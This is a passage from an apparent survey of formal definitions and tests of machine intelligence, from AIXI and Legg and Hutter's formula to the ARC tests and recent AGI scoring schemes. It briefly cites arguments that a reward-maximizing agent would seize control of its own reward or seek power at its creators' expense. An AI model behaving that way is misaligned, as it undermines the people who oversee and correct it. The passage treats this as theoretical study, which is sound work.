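Another problem is that no program can calculate K for every environment. Someone who finds a program that describes an environment cannot always be sure it is the shortest, because some shorter programs may still be running and no general method can determine which of them will ever finish.

Legg and Hutter replied that a definition does not have to be a practical test. Mathematicians define a random infinite sequence as one with no significant regularity, even though nobody can check for every regularity. If they defined it as a sequence that passes a particular list of tests, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passes them all. The argument also counts against Boring's definition, since a program built only to answer common IQ questions could score well and be useless at everything else.

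Nobody can calculate this definition, so it has to serve as a guide for approximations. In 2000 Hutter proposed a version of AIXI that considers only programs up to *l* bits long and runs each for at most *t* steps. It needs on the order of *t* × 2^*l* steps, so even a limit of 100 bits multiplies the work by about 10^30. Genewein and colleagues report that better approximations exist but remain impractical, and that the theory has not been the main driver of modern AI.

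In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022), the philosopher Sven Neth argues that two common defenses of Solomonoff's method conflict. To the objection that its predictions depend on the choice of language, defenders reply that predictors based on different machines agree in the long run. To the objection that the method is not computable, they reply that it has computable approximations. But no computable approximation behaves like the original in the long run, so defenders cannot use both replies.

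Universal intelligence also doesn't account for how much computation an agent uses, because Legg and Hutter treated efficiency as a separate quality. An agent that follows a table of prepared answers can therefore score arbitrarily close to AIXI. Leike and Hutter proved this with an agent that copies AIXI's actions from a table for enough rounds, after which its actions can be anything. If each round has ten possible outcomes, each extra round makes the table about ten times longer.

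### An agent outside its world

AIXI treats the world as something separate from itself. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not expect the game to change how he thinks. A real AI system runs on a computer inside the world, and someone can unplug it or alter its program. AIXI can't represent this properly because it considers only computable environments and is not computable itself. For the same reason, it can't consider an environment that contains another AIXI.

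One simple repair is to make the agent predict its own actions along with its observations and rewards. Wyeth and Hutter tested this idea in about the easiest environment possible, where each reward equals the action the agent has just taken. They proved that for some sequences of actions the agent never fully learns this rule. A technical adjustment to the probabilities fixes this in environments without chance. The failure also requires specially chosen actions, and Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether the agent would ever choose them.

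It is harder still for two agents to predict each other. Suppose each has a list of policies the other might follow, and works out its own best response to that list. If Alice's best policy is missing from Bob's list, we can add it. But Bob may then choose a different policy, which may be missing from Alice's list. Adding it may change Alice's policy again, and so on without end. Researchers have called this the grain-of-truth problem, because each agent's beliefs must give some weight to the other's true policy.

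In 2015, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, used an imaginary device called a reflective oracle to escape this loop. The oracle answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. Leike and others built on this to solve the problem for agents that still treat themselves as separate from the world.

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) extended the solution to agents that treat themselves as part of the world. They replaced environments with "universes" that contain both the agent and its surroundings. The agent predicts its own actions together with its observations. They proved that there is a predictor that can reason consistently about universes containing agents that use the same predictor. Unlike AIXI, an agent can now consider both itself and others like it, and such agents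 can learn to predict one another accurately.

The change affects how an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Under standard game theory, an agent should defect even against an exact copy of itself. Meulemans and colleagues argue that an embedded agent can treat its own decision to cooperate as evidence that its copy will cooperate too, which makes cooperating the better choice.

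Their agents are idealized and still depend on a choice of language. The agents begin by favoring universes with short descriptions, so someone has to choose the language for those descriptions. The intelligence score may also need rethinking. It compares agents by putting each of them into the same environments, which is harder to make sense of when the environment's description includes the agent.

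### Goals as rewards

The formula also reduces every goal to collecting reward. Legg and Hutter did not want to assume that an agent understands language, so they used reward instead of instructions to set its goals. They compared reward to the treats used in animal training. A dog may only want treats, but a trainer can use them to teach it many different tricks. Legg and Hutter accepted that an agent might be intelligent without pursuing any goal, but thought its intelligence would then be unobservable and have no practical consequences.

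In a game, the rules can supply the reward, but the physical universe has no rewards for particular agents. Legg and Hutter agreed that it would be more accurate to add a separate goal system, which would examine the state of the world and reward the agent accordingly. An agent in full control of its own reward could set it to the maximum, which they compared to taking drugs.

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) generalizes AIXI from maximizing reward to maximizing any continuous utility function, a rule that assigns a value to each possible course of events. One motive is the argument that a reward-maximizing AIXI would seek power at its creators' expense, no matter what they rewarded. To score agents by utility, an examiner would also have to decide which utility functions to include and how much each one counts.

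### The appeal to Occam's razor

Weighting environments by 2^(−K) builds in Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Legg and Hutter defended this with a typical intelligence test question, which asks for the next number in the series 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people answer 10. The polynomial 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also fits these numbers, but its next value is 58. Examiners accept only 10, so they evidently think it is intelligent to prefer the simpler rule.

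Prediction requires some preference of this kind, because if every possible continuation of a series counts equally, no method does better than guessing on average. Mathematicians call such results No Free Lunch theorems, but these theorems do not show that the right preference is for short programs.

In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) welcome the idea of judging intelligence by decisions in a wide range of environments, but they reject the formula's heavier weighting of simple environments. They object that "simplicity" is vague, and they know of no serious reason to believe that simple environments are more likely than complex ones.

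Dominitz and Manski are mainly concerned with missing data. For example, suppose half the people in a poll respond, and 60% of those who do support a certain candidate. Support among everyone in the poll could then be anywhere from 30% to 80%. Pollsters get a single figure of 60% by assuming that the other half have the same opinions, but they cannot check this assumption by polling more people if half of those don't respond either.

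Dominitz and Manski prefer decision theory, which rules out any option that is never better than some alternative and is sometimes worse. Several options usually remain, with no single best way to choose among them. On this view, an agent's average score over all environments depends on a choice of weights that the facts do not determine.

The formula is not vague, because K is exact once someone has chosen a reference machine. AIXI also keeps every hypothesis that fits the evidence, not only the simplest. But it does have the missing-data problem. When no available evidence can separate two hypotheses, they keep the relative weights that the reference machine gave them. In Leike and Hutter's proof, this is why evidence never reduces the weight AIXI gives to the threat.

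Hutter no longer defends simplicity as an absolute standard. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) point out that any set of probabilities is a preference for simplicity in some language, because we can always design a language that gives the most likely things the shortest names. They suggest favoring what is accessible instead, meaning what a short program can produce using all the information the predictor already has. For example, a person with an internet connection can get the text of *Hamlet* with a one-line command, while someone offline may need to type the whole play.

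Ebtekar and colleagues prove that another predictor can outperform theirs by more than a fixed amount only if its code contains extra information about the data. This is a good answer for people making predictions, who have to start from what they know. However, the theorem covers only prediction, and the worst failures that Leike and Hutter found occur when an agent has to act. The theorem also doesn't provide a common scale of intelligence, because two examiners with different information would weight the environments differently and could still rank the same two agents in opposite orders.

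## Computable tests and rival formulas, 2009–2026

Nobody can calculate an agent's universal intelligence, and an agent's rank can depend on the language used to describe environments. From 2009, several researchers tried to repair the formula or turn it into a practical test. Others preferred to define intelligence as how well an agent learns rather than how much reward it collects.

### Changing the weights

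In 2009 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard pointed out that a bad reference machine can cause problems, and proposed leaving out every environment below some minimum complexity. Changing the reference machine affects scores mainly through the few simplest environments. Without them, the weight is spread over many more environments, so no single one matters much.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, saw several problems with requiring test environments to have a minimum complexity. Nobody knows where to set the minimum. A test without simple environments can't distinguish between animals or programs that can manage only simple ones. Complex environments also take longer to explore, so an examiner needs more time to get a reliable score.

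In a 2010 paper, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel kept the idea of success across many environments but stopped weighting the environments by simplicity. His "pragmatic general intelligence" instead weights each environment and goal by how likely the agent is to face it. A second version also accounts for the computing resources the agent uses, which Legg and Hutter had deliberately left out. Goertzel's definition fits real agents better, since a person's intelligence has to work in human surroundings. But somebody has to supply the probabilities, and two examiners who expect an agent to face different problems can still rank it differently.

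### The anytime test

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe wanted a test that could score a person, an ape or a program, however fast or slow, and that an examiner could stop at any time. They still averaged performance over environments generated by a reference machine, but changed almost everything else.

They replaced K with a measure of complexity that a computer can calculate. For each program that produces the environment, they add its length in bits to the logarithm of the longest time it takes to respond in any of a fixed number of rounds. The environment's complexity is the lowest of these sums. For example, with logarithms to base 2, a 20-bit program that needs up to 1,024 steps to respond gives 20 + 10 = 30, while a 25-bit program for the same environment that needs up to 8 steps gives 25 + 3 = 28.

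They also drew a limited sample of environments and never used one twice. They estimated that with the original weights, about 16 very simple environments would make up roughly 95% of the test.

The anytime test gives rewards between −1 and 1 and uses only environments in which an agent acting at random has an expected total reward of zero. Otherwise a fast but stupid agent could collect points by acting often. In one example, a robot sees three cells, one with a white ball, one with a black ball and one empty. It presses one of three buttons, gaining a point if the matching cell holds the white ball and losing a point if it holds the black one. The white ball is in the first cell half the time and the black ball never is, so a robot that always presses the first button averages 0.5 points per press. Always pressing either of the other buttons averages −0.25, and pressing at random averages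 zero. A robot that always presses the button for the white ball's cell averages 1.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also required that an agent can always affect its later rewards. This rules out the environment in Leike and Hutter's later proof, where an agent that departs from a certain policy even once never earns anything again. However, similar environments can meet both conditions. Suppose an agent can rest or move, and it earns 1 in every round until it first moves, loses 1 for that move, and afterwards gains or loses 0.001 per round depending on what it does. A random agent rests once on average before moving, so its expected gain of 1 is cancelled by the loss of 1 when it moves. An agent that always rests averages 1 per round, the highest possible score. One such environment would have little effect in a large sample, but a badly chosen reference machine could make hundreds of variations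 on it simple.

The test adapts to the agent taking it. It begins with a complexity of 1 and a time limit of one microsecond. After each environment, the time limit grows by half, and the complexity rises or falls with the agent's reward. The score at any moment is the average reward over the environments so far.

People would score badly on this schedule. The first 35 environments each last less than a second, so someone who needs a second to act scores zero on all of them. After about four minutes that person has faced 46 environments, and even a perfect performance on the last 11 would give a score of only 11/46, or 0.24. After an hour the highest possible score would be about a third, while a program that acts within microseconds could approach 1. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe knew that slow agents would begin with many zeros. They noted that an examiner who knows something about the agent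 can start with a longer time limit, and they offered another version that counts actions instead of seconds.

### Twenty people against Q-learning

A year later, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing humans and AI agents*, tried a simplified version that ignored speed. They compared 20 students and staff from a university department with Q-learning, a standard program that keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action brings in each situation.

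Each participant faced seven environments, each a network of three to nine connected cells. Two figures called Good and Evil moved through the cells in repeating patterns, leaving positive and negative rewards. They appeared on screen as neutral symbols, so participants had to work out which was which and where each would go next. The smallest environment allowed 20 moves and the largest 80. The whole test took 350 moves, or about 20 minutes. The researchers also ran a Q-learning algorithm on the same tests.

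People earned an average reward of 0.237 and Q-learning 0.259, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both did worse in more complex environments, with correlations between complexity and reward of −0.26 for people and −0.44 for Q-learning. The complexity measure therefore partly predicted which environments each would find hard, but the test did not show that people were more intelligent than a simple program.

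Insa-Cabrera and colleagues had helped Q-learning by choosing its settings from 400 combinations, each tried in a thousand practice sessions. Even so, they mostly blamed the test. They did not consider Q-learning very intelligent, so they concluded that their environments were not general enough. They suspected that favoring short descriptions produces very simple patterns and leaves almost no chance of rich interaction, even in complex environments. They wanted environments where an agent can build on what it already knows and must deal with other agents.

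In *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone* (2012), the same team added that the exercises had been independent of each other, so people could not reuse what they had learned. Good and Evil had also never reacted to anyone, and the environments had few enough possible situations for Q-learning to keep track of them all.

The researchers reasonably rejected a test that put people level with Q-learning, but they could do so only because they already had an informal idea of which was more intelligent and trusted it more than the measurement. Someone who followed Boring and defined intelligence as what the test measures would have had to accept the tie. The experiment is only weak evidence against the original formula, because the prototype did not generate its environments with a universal language and had no time limits.

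### Sampling random programs

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, stayed much closer to the formula. As environments, they used random programs in BF, a language with eight symbols, to which they added an instruction for chance events. Each extra bit of length halves the chance of generating a particular program, so short programs dominate the sample and nobody has to calculate K. An agent's score, its Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, is its average reward over the sample.

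This also saves a great deal of computation. According to Legg and Veness, finding the complexity of a single 15-symbol program for the C-test had required running more than two trillion programs. The drawback is that they knew only the length of one program that produces an environment, not the environment's complexity.

They also compromised by giving every trial a fixed number of rounds and throwing out programs that took more than 1,000 steps to respond. They adopted Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's idea that a random agent should score zero, and achieved this by running each program twice, once with all its rewards reversed.

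Legg and Veness tested six agents. With 100,000 rounds per trial, the ranking from lowest to highest was:

1. Random, which chooses any action with equal probability
2. Freq, which tracks the average reward of each action and ignores observations
3. Q(0), a basic form of Q-learning
4. Q(λ), a more general form of Q-learning
5. HLQ(λ), which also adjusts its own learning rate
6. MC-AIXI, an approximation of AIXI that builds a model of its environment and plans by simulation

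This was the order they expected. In shorter trials, every agent that learns scored lower. MC-AIXI lost its lead because it learns slowly, but the other agents kept their order. In this test, unlike in the original formula, the examiner decides how much early success counts by choosing the trial length.

Legg and Veness tested how much the reference machine mattered by varying the number of symbols in BF and swapping the order in which programs output observations and rewards. The results changed little, which is encouraging, but all the variations were small changes to one language, and Legg and Veness called their result "one data point". MC-AIXI's top ranking is also less impressive because the program approximates the agent that, by definition, maximizes the original score.

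No humans took this test, and they might have done badly if they had. Legg and Veness looked through their environments and found many of those with programs of about 30 symbols incomprehensible. They suspected that people had only tied with Q-learning in the other team's experiment because algorithms are better suited than people to simple random patterns. BF programs may also favor algorithms over people.

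### Wang's adaptation under insufficient resources

Pei Wang defines intelligence as adaptation "with insufficient knowledge and resources", a definition that was already on Legg and Hutter's list. He means the system has limited computing power, must respond in time, and may meet problems its designers did not prepare it for. Wang has built a reasoning system called NARS on this idea.

*The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2022) distinguishes skill from intelligence. Skill, written S(t), is how well a system solves problems at time t. Intelligence is closer to S′(t), the rate at which skill improves. Suppose one system solves 90% of the problems on a test both today and a month from now, while another goes from 20% to 50%. The second system is more intelligent by this measure, although the first is still more skilled. A program that starts afresh each time has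 an S′(t) of zero, however good it is. A typical machine-learning system improves during training and then levels off, whereas Wang expects S′(t) to stay roughly constant throughout the life of a system like NARS.

A system can keep improving at a constant rate only on a scale without an upper limit. At its current rate, the system that gained 30 points in a month would reach 100% in less than two more months. Its score would then stop rising, so it would appear to have lost its intelligence. Wang did not propose a scale that avoids this. He thought comparing systems was more important than giving them numbers, and he suggested ranking a system by the share of other systems it outperforms.

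Wang supported his view by citing the IQ score, which originally reflected a rate of learning because it was a child's mental age divided by their actual age. But modern IQ scores are no longer calculated this way.

Wang also thought that researchers with very different ideas of intelligence cannot meaningfully compare their systems. If he is right, no common test could show that NARS is more or less intelligent than a program built only to solve particular problems.

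Wang published a longer defense of the definition in 2019. In 2020 the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* devoted a special issue to it, with Wang's reply and commentaries by researchers including Legg, François Chollet and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. Sutton preferred the AI pioneer John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world, which is close to Legg and Hutter's definition. The exchange did not settle the question, and Wang wrote in 2022 that a clear definition of intelligence "is exactly what is lacking".

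Wang's definition had also come first in Monett and Lewis's survey, but respondents rated each definition separately, so someone could endorse Wang's along with several others. Endorsing it did not require anyone to give up another definition or test a system differently.

### Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency

Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, also wanted to separate intelligence from skill. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he defined intelligence as "the efficiency with which a learning system turns experience and priors into skill" at tasks it has not met before. Leaving out some weights for the importance of tasks and the likelihood of different courses of training, his formula is:

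intelligence = average over tasks of (skill × generalization difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience)

- Skill is the level of performance that the system reaches on the task.
- Generalization difficulty is how much of the task's solution is still missing once someone has the shortest program that does perfectly in training.
- Priors are how much of the solution the system already contains before training.
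- Experience is how much useful new information about the solution the system receives during training.

Suppose two systems both reach a skill of 0.8 on a task with a generalization difficulty of 0.5, and both start with priors of 0.1. The first needs experience of 0.1 and scores 0.8 × 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.1) = 2. The second needs experience of 0.7 and scores 0.8 × 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.7) = 0.5. They end up equally skilled, but the first is four times as intelligent on this task. If the shortest program that fits the training examples solves the whole task, the generalization difficulty is zero and the task adds nothing to any system's score.

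Chollet measured these quantities with algorithmic complexity, as Legg and Hutter did, so his formula is not computable either and still needs a reference language. The choice of language matters less, because he divides one complexity by another instead of using 2^(−K) as a weight. If the shortest solution is a million bits long, a 1,000-bit translator changes the ratio by only about a tenth of a percentage point, but for a solution of a few hundred bits it could change the ratio completely.

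The formula also does not provide a universal scale. Someone has to choose which tasks to include, and Chollet argued that researchers should compare general AI with human intelligence and give it starting knowledge similar to that of humans. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe had tried hard to avoid favoring humans in this way.

The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) welcomes the definition but doubts that "the sprawling intuitive notion of intelligence" reduces to it. It treats efficient learning as one manifestation of intelligence. Most people would probably also call a wise old judge intelligent, even if she now learns slowly.

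### The ARC tests

Along with the definition, Chollet published a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the test taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles are meant to be new to everyone and to need only basic knowledge that all people share, such as what an object is and how to count.

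The ARC tests implement Chollet's formula only loosely. On the first two versions, the main score is the share of puzzles solved. Nobody calculates a puzzle's generalization difficulty or a test taker's priors and experience. The design is meant to keep priors and experience roughly equal across test takers, which is plausible for programs written from scratch but much less so for a language model trained on a large part of the internet. Its developers may also have trained it on thousands of similar puzzles. The formula would lower the model's score for all that experience, but the ARC score doesn't adjust for it.

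The ARC organizers report how much each result cost. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the tests, found that systems with similar accuracy differed in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand, and cited this as support for Chollet's approach. However, the cost of running a system mainly reflects how much computing it does during the test, whereas Chollet's formula divides by what the system knew beforehand and what it learned in training. A system that is cheap to run may therefore have needed far more training than an expensive one.

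Wang agreed with much of Chollet's definition, but he thought the ARC puzzles depended too heavily on vision to be a suitable test of NARS.

ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the tests, announced a harder second version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025 and a third a year later. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with interactive environments similar to games. A player receives no instructions and has to explore, work out how the environment behaves, discover the goal and plan how to reach it.

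| Test | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | OpenAI's o3 | 3% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2025 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Frontier models | under 1% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% standard, 99.9% adapted |
| ARC-AGI-3 | November 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% standard, 100% adapted |

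The 3% comes from Chollet and colleagues' paper on ARC-AGI-2, and the December 2025 score comes from ARC Prize. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the third version, reports that people could solve all of that version's environments when the best models scored under 1%. The September scores appear in the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quoted ARC Prize's November results for GPT-6.2 Astra.

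Each Astra model has two scores because it was run with two different software setups. In the standard setup, used for every company's models, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The adapted setup also preserves the model's reasoning between requests. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, noted that GPT-6 Astra's adapted run was also cheaper, at $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the standard run.

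People taking the test remember their own reasoning, so the adapted setup is closer to how a person works, but the standard setup makes it easier to compare models from different companies. The choice of setup affects how models compare. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup in November, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3% on that setup but behind its 100% on the adapted one. ARC Prize now publishes both results side by side, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

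### Why a perfect score does not prove AGI

ARC Prize did not take these results as a sign that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived, though some people did. The foundation says it aims to measure progress toward systems that learn new skills efficiently, and that nobody should treat top marks on ARC-AGI-3 as proof of AGI. Mike Knoop, who founded it with Chollet, wrote of GPT-6 Astra that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

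ARC Prize's test design explains this caution. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), its report on the previous year's competition, describes every version as "easy for humans, hard for AI". The designers look for tasks that people can do and current systems can't. A low score therefore shows that a system lacks a human ability, but a high score shows only that it has closed this particular gap, and there may be others that the designers left out or had not thought of. Systems began to do well on the first version by using much more computing power, but the second version exposed new weaknesses, and the third tested exploration and planning, which the earlier puzzles had not required.

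*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a related objection, that tests built around one class of abstract puzzle may measure aptitude for those puzzles instead of general intelligence. This applies less to ARC-AGI-3, whose environments vary more and require a wider range of abilities. But they are all short games with a hidden goal, and doing well at them is limited evidence that a system could, say, run a laboratory for a year.

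ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to Chollet's definition than the earlier versions. Its scoring compares the number of actions that people and AI systems need, which gives some indication of how quickly they learn within a game. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. This is good evidence that it can learn unfamiliar games efficiently once it has been trained. It doesn't show how much experience the model needed to become this efficient, which also matters under Chollet's definition.

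### What built on what

Work on universal intelligence clearly developed from the C-test through Legg and Hutter's formula to the anytime test. Legg and Veness then adopted the anytime test's zero baseline but objected to the environments in the follow-up experiment. These researchers read one another's work, shared most of their mathematics and could say exactly where they disagreed.

Wang's work on NARS did not depend on the formula or any of its repairs. Chollet used the formula's theory of complexity, but to measure how efficiently a system learns, and his puzzles did not continue the anytime test. Wang and Chollet nevertheless reached similar views. In the earlier example of two agents and 200 tasks, both would favor the agent that can learn over the one with ready-made answers. Nobody has proved their definitions equivalent, and Wang's is too inexact for anyone to attempt a proof.

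The tests have converged more than the definitions. In 2010 Hernández-Orallo and Dowe compared their anytime test to a random collection of video games in which players start with easy games and get more time as they reach harder ones. ARC-AGI-3 looks much like that, except that people designed its games instead of drawing them from a universal language. Designing them by hand avoids the strange environments that random programs produce, but makes the score depend on what the designers thought of.

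Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, classify Legg and Hutter, Goertzel, Hernández-Orallo and Chollet as realists, who treat intelligence as a single capacity on which very different systems can be compared. Pluralists deny that such a capacity exists. Desert ants find their way home by keeping track of the direction and distance they have walked, which works well on open ground but would fail in a forest full of obstacles. A pluralist sees no sense in asking whether the ant is more intelligent than a bird that navigates by landmarks. Averaging their performance across environments does give an answer, but someone must first decide how much weight to give deserts and forests.

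## Definitions of AGI meet systems that might satisfy them, 2023–2026

Disagreements among AI researchers about the meaning of intelligence had little practical effect while programs could do only a few of the things people do. By 2023, large language models could write, program and answer questions on almost any subject, and some people thought these models were already artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI had also put the term in its agreement with Microsoft, so its definition could affect a company's rights and income.

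The term AGI comes from a 1997 article by Mark Gubrud about military technology. Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel popularized it among computer scientists starting in 2001. Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* describes the early AGI researchers as outsiders who wanted the field to be ambitious again. They did not expect machines to stop at the human level, which Goertzel calls "an arbitrary point". The term's meaning has since drifted. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that many people now say AGI when they mean superhuman ability, or when they are asking whether a machine is conscious.

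### Google DeepMind's levels

A Google DeepMind group that included Legg tried to organize the competing definitions of AGI. Its paper, *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), reviewed nine of them and found weaknesses in most. The Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, often shows only how easily people are fooled. Definitions that require consciousness are hard to apply because there is no agreed way to test a machine for it. Legg and Goertzel's description, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do, doesn't specify which tasks or which people.

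Morris and colleagues concluded that a definition of AGI should concern what a system can do, not how it does it, and should cover both the breadth of its abilities and how good they are. The definition should require the ability to learn new tasks but not a robot body, and it should not depend on whether anyone has deployed the system. They wanted the tasks to be ones that people value outside the laboratory, and they wanted a series of levels instead of a single threshold.

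They therefore used two scales, one separating narrow systems from general ones and the other comparing performance with that of people who have the relevant skill. A general system has to reach the standard on most non-physical tasks.

| Level of general AI | Standard on most tasks | Earlier definitions that roughly match |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging | equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, who wrote in 2023 that language models already were AGI |
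| Competent | at least the median skilled adult | Legg's, and several others |
| Expert | at least the 90th percentile | |
| Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | OpenAI's |
| Superhuman | better than every human | superintelligence |

In September 2023 Morris and colleagues placed ChatGPT and its rivals at the Emerging level. The models were already Competent at some tasks, such as writing short essays and simple programs, but not at most tasks.

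Carnap did something similar for probability. Someone who said AGI had arrived in 2023 and someone who said it was still far away could both be right, because they meant different levels. Each could keep their definition under a narrower name. However, the levels don't help with disputes about what to include, and they depend on a list of tasks that Morris and colleagues left for later work.

Suppose a system performs at the 95th percentile on 60 tasks and at the 20th percentile on 40 others. It reaches the Expert standard on most of the 100 tasks, so it is an Expert AGI. If an examiner adds another 40 tasks that it does equally badly, it falls below the Competent standard on 80 of the 140, so it is not even a Competent AGI. Legg and Hutter's formula had a similar problem with the choice of reference machine. The choice of tasks is easier to argue about, though, because people can discuss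 whether a task matters.

### OpenAI's charter and its agreement with Microsoft

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Morris and colleagues liked the emphasis on results and thought economic value might serve as a measure. They objected that some tasks that require intelligence have no clear price, and that a system may be able to do a job even if no one is allowed or willing to use it for that job. The charter also doesn't specify whether "work" includes physical work, which would make the standard much harder to meet.

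The definition mattered to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, because OpenAI said in 2023 that its commercial terms with Microsoft covered only technology short of AGI. The charter's wording would have been hard to apply in a contract. Hanna and Bender (2025) report in *The Myth of AGI* that the two companies used a much more exact test, according to a leaked agreement: whether the system could generate $100 billion in profit.

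Two accountants applying this test would probably get similar answers, which is not true of most definitions of intelligence. But profit depends on prices, competitors and costs as well as a system's abilities. A company that sold, at cost, a system capable of every office job would never reach the threshold, while a company with a very successful narrow product might. The test may have suited the contract, which had to settle when one company had earned enough from the other's investment, without being a good definition of general intelligence.

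OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not expect the charter definition to identify a date for AGI. In a 2024 interview quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, he said he no longer thought of AGI as "like a moment in time", and that he and the interviewer would probably disagree even about the year.

Wording also has a large effect on forecasts. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* cites surveys in which experts' median date was 2047 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 2116 for the full automation of labor. These dates are 69 years apart, though they should be close together because jobs consist of tasks.

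### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) tries to replace the argument over what counts as AGI with a numerical score. Its 33 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model of human abilities. They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a "well-educated adult". They use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model to divide these abilities into ten areas, each worth 10 points.

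| Area | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if a glass bottle falls on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out a hidden sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
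| Long-term memory storage | Recall a grocery list from an earlier conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses of a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say which of two notes is higher | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much of a passage as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

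The ten separate scores are more informative than the total. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories, a combination that would be very strange in a person. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90 in total and still have a kind of amnesia, and recommend reporting all ten scores.

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the equal weights are a choice, and the list of areas is one too. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), which uses the ten areas to compare people and machines, gives McGrew's list of 16 broad human abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical and sensory ones. McGrew's list treats long-term storage and retrieval as one ability, whereas the AGI score counts them separately. If the two were combined into one area and all nine areas had equal weight, GPT-5 would score 61 instead of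 57, while GPT-4's score would hardly change.

How the scores are combined matters much more. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), which appeared the same month, objects that an average lets great strength in one area hide a complete lack of ability in another. GPT-5 averages 57%, the same as a system that scores 57% in every area. With a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, the even system still gets 57% but GPT-5 gets zero, because one of its scores is zero. The paper combines results from a range of such averages and gives GPT-5 about 24%. Both totals use the same test results, so the 33-point difference comes entirely from different views about whether strengths can make up for weaknesses.

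Graders may also disagree about the scores, because Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks and leave people to judge whether a system can do them. Suppose a model saves notes on every conversation, searches them the next day and correctly recalls a grocery list. Hendrycks and colleagues call such arrangements "capability contortions", which hide the lack of a real memory. Morris and colleagues judge a system by what it can do and ignore how it does it, so by their standard the model remembers. Whether graders count this as memory could change a system's score by as much as ten points.

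A score of 100 is also a higher standard than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests, because it requires mastery of every area, including calculus. Many people with university degrees have not achieved this, so the definition, taken literally, would imply that they lack general intelligence.

Hendrycks and colleagues also gave separate names to kinds of AI that people often discuss under the heading of AGI, and these distinctions may prove more useful than the score. "Pandemic AI" could create a dangerous new pathogen, "Recursive AI" could carry out AI research without human help, and "Replacement AI" could do almost every job better and more cheaply than people. Any of these might arrive before or after AGI. A government worried about pathogens can test for that ability directly, without first deciding whether the system is generally intelligent.

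### More definitions of intelligence

Other researchers went on proposing definitions of intelligence itself. Most began by explaining what was wrong with the existing ones.

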